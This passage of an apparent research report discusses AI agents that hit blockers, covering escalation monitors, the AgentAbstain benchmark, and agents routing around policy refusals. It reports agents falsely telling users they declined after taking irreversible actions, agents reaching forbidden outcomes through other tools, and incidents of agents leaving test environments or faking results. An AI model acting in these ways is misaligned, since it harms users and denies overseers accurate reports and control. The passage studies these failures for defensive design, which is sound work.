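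Qwen3-Coder 30B hardly used the tool and usually submitted unverified work instead. Chen and colleagues added a monitor to this model's harness. When the results of the agent's calls matched a known pattern of evidence, the monitor reminded the agent to consider what work was still possible and offered a partly completed ticket. On 102 new tasks, the share of blocked runs that asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script removed the blocker whenever the agent asked for help, and the share of successful repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on ordinary tasks barely changed.

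Asking for help also has drawbacks. In ten runs with a temporary fault, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over the task without having changed anything, although a few more tries would have worked. GPT-5.6 Terra also reviewed the tickets and rated 74.1% of them as sufficient for somebody to act on. Most of the others lacked a clear account of what the agent had already done or checked. GPT-5.6 Terra rated its own tickets highest, though it could not see which model had written each one. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) also warns that escalation can cause alert fatigue or shift the burden to people.

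An agent's request for help can also be a request for more permissions. In one ticket that the researchers reproduce, the agent asks a person for write access to the source folder. That was the right request in the benchmark, but it has the same weaknesses as any other approval prompt. If an agent asks for a permission that could let it cause a permanent loss, it is safer for the person to perform the step than to grant the permission.

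OpenAI is also trying to change the incentive. It says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This raises *s* in the inequality above. The reward has to depend on the task really being blocked, or the agent will learn to give up on difficult work. OpenAI has not published results that isolate the effect of this change.

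### Agents that act and then say they declined

An agent can also stop too late. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in July with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a reason not to go ahead, such as a missing detail, conflicting records or a needed tool that the agent lacks. An agent passes only if it completes the ordinary task and either declines the other or asks for clarification, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

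The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the ordinary tasks correctly but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. The tasks they should have declined ended in four ways:

| Did the agent go ahead? | What it told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No | That it was declining, or needed clarification | 59.9% |
| No | Nothing that made this clear | 17.8% |
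| Yes | Nothing that suggested it had declined | 19.7% |
| Yes | That it had declined | 2.6% |

The 115 runs (2.6%) are the most troubling, because the user has no reason to look for damage. Most came from tasks that asked for a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file. On those tasks, GPT-5.1 behaved this way in 10.1% of the runs where it should have declined, and GPT-5.2 in 8.6%.

Liu and colleagues describe these actions as irreversible, but their automatic check looks for any change the task was meant to make, and a user could undo some of those changes. The false statement may not be deliberate either. In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook under conditions that contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. An agent in that position may sincerely decline the rest of the task after it has done the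 harmful part.

A model that solved the ordinary task in a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to correctly decline the other. Higher stakes made little difference, with models refusing in 63.0% of runs when a task would change something and 62.0% when it asked only for information. When the problem emerged during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's result, which resembles the gap in ImpasseBench.

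Each model attempted each task only once, and language models wrote the tasks and judged the replies, so small differences between models mean little. In the flight example, the interface could require a reservation on the replacement flight before allowing the cancellation, or an adapter could hold the cancellation until the whole task commits. Either way, the agent could discover the contradiction before the customer loses a seat.

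### Is a missing action better than a refused one?

An agent might search less for a workaround when an operation is left out of its interface than when the operation is listed but refused, because a refusal confirms that the operation exists. But a refusal message can also say that the action is forbidden, which the agent isn't told if the operation is simply missing. No study seems to have compared the two designs directly by giving the same agents the same tasks under each.

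The closest comparison suggests that the explanation for a failure affects whether agents look for another way. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave nine low-cost models 43 tasks in which the obvious tool failed. They varied the reason for the failure and whether a second tool could produce the same outcome. The table shows simple averages across the models for the 35 everyday tasks, using only runs where the second tool was available and nothing pointed to it.

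| What the agent saw | Runs in which it reached the outcome with the other tool | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal that cited a policy | 16% | 3–30% |
| A technical fault | 44% | 17–67% |
| A failure with no reason given | 46% | 21–74% |

The models treated an unexplained failure much like a fault and looked for another way. A stated policy made them less likely to do so, but didn't reliably stop them. An absent tool also comes without a reason, so agents might respond to it as they do to an unexplained failure. But an absent tool never produces a failed call, so an agent may plan its work differently from the start. When Lian and colleagues removed the second tool, no model reached the outcome, because the design left no other route.

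Results from AgentAbstain do not settle the question either. Averaged over the 17 models, agents passed 67% of the pairs with a necessary tool missing and 56% of those with a failing tool. Among only the pairs whose ordinary task the model could do, it declined correctly in 78% and 76% of cases, respectively. Most of the gap in pass rates therefore comes from easier tasks in the missing-tool pairs. A failing tool is also not the same as a refused one. ImpasseBench includes both a missing package and source code that the agent cannot change, but these blockers need different repairs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of a refusal.

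Leaving out an action can also backfire if other destructive tools remain, as happened with some small models in Kovalenko and Redchych's tests. The agents in Boundary-Bench rarely gave up when they met limits nobody had told them about.

The wording of a refusal also matters. In the same experiment by Lian and colleagues, adding one sentence of ordinary troubleshooting advice to the refusal, of a kind that would have helped after a fault, raised the share of runs that reached the forbidden outcome to between 46% and 100% for seven of the nine models. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to building agent harnesses, warns that a bare "denied" also encourages retries and workarounds. It recommends naming the person or rule that blocked the action and stating that the action was not performed.

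Developers can leave out an operation and also tell the agent that it is missing, with an instruction such as "These tools cannot delete volumes. If a task requires it, stop and ask an administrator." The agent still cannot delete volumes with these tools, and it has less reason to mistake a deliberate limit for a fault. The results above make this a sensible default, although nobody appears to have tested it.

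### Are structural limits pointless against capable agents?

One objection to this approach is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way around any limit. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent incidents like the one in July as agents improve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

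Persistence makes the objection stronger. If each call has a chance *h* of finding a route that the developers overlooked, the chance of finding one in *n* calls is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

Suppose *h* is 1 in 1,000, an invented figure. The chance is then about 3.8% over the 38.9 calls that agents in ImpasseBench made after they had enough evidence to stop, and about 1.7% over the 17.5 calls they made with the help tool. Real calls are neither independent nor equally promising, and a more capable agent would have a higher *h*. But the formula shows why a limit that holds in a short test may fail over thousands of long runs. Developers are aiming for an *h* of zero, because then making more calls doesn't raise the chance.

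Lian and colleagues saw something similar in a small test with real software. The user asked an agent to put a customer file in a folder shared with an outside company, which a policy forbade. One version of the policy blocked only the usual tool for moving files. The file still reached the folder in many runs, sometimes because the agent used a different tool from the start and never triggered the block. The other version blocked every tool that could write to the folder. Agents still tried, but the file did not reach the folder in any of 60 runs. The agents were no more restrained under this version, so the difference came from how completely the policy blocked writing to the folder.

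That test used inexpensive models and a folder with only a few ways in, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest agents. AuthorityLens found hundreds of outcomes still within reach in a mode meant for planning, which suggests that complete coverage is rare in general-purpose agents. Complete coverage is more realistic for a handful of serious losses.

How much an agent's skill matters also depends on where the limit is. An agent needs only a stray token to get around a missing tool, as happened at PocketOS. To get around a deletion delay that the hosting company applies to every customer, it would have to break into the company's systems. That is much harder, but the July incident shows that it is no longer safe to assume an agent can't do it, so it is still worth keeping a copy of the data where the agent can't reach it.

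The objection therefore shows that structural limits can fail, but they are still useful. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that isolation and least privilege are as vital as ever but that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Better behaviour and an easy way to ask for help make agents less likely to try to get around a limit, but neither has stopped it entirely. The limit matters most in the runs where those measures fail.
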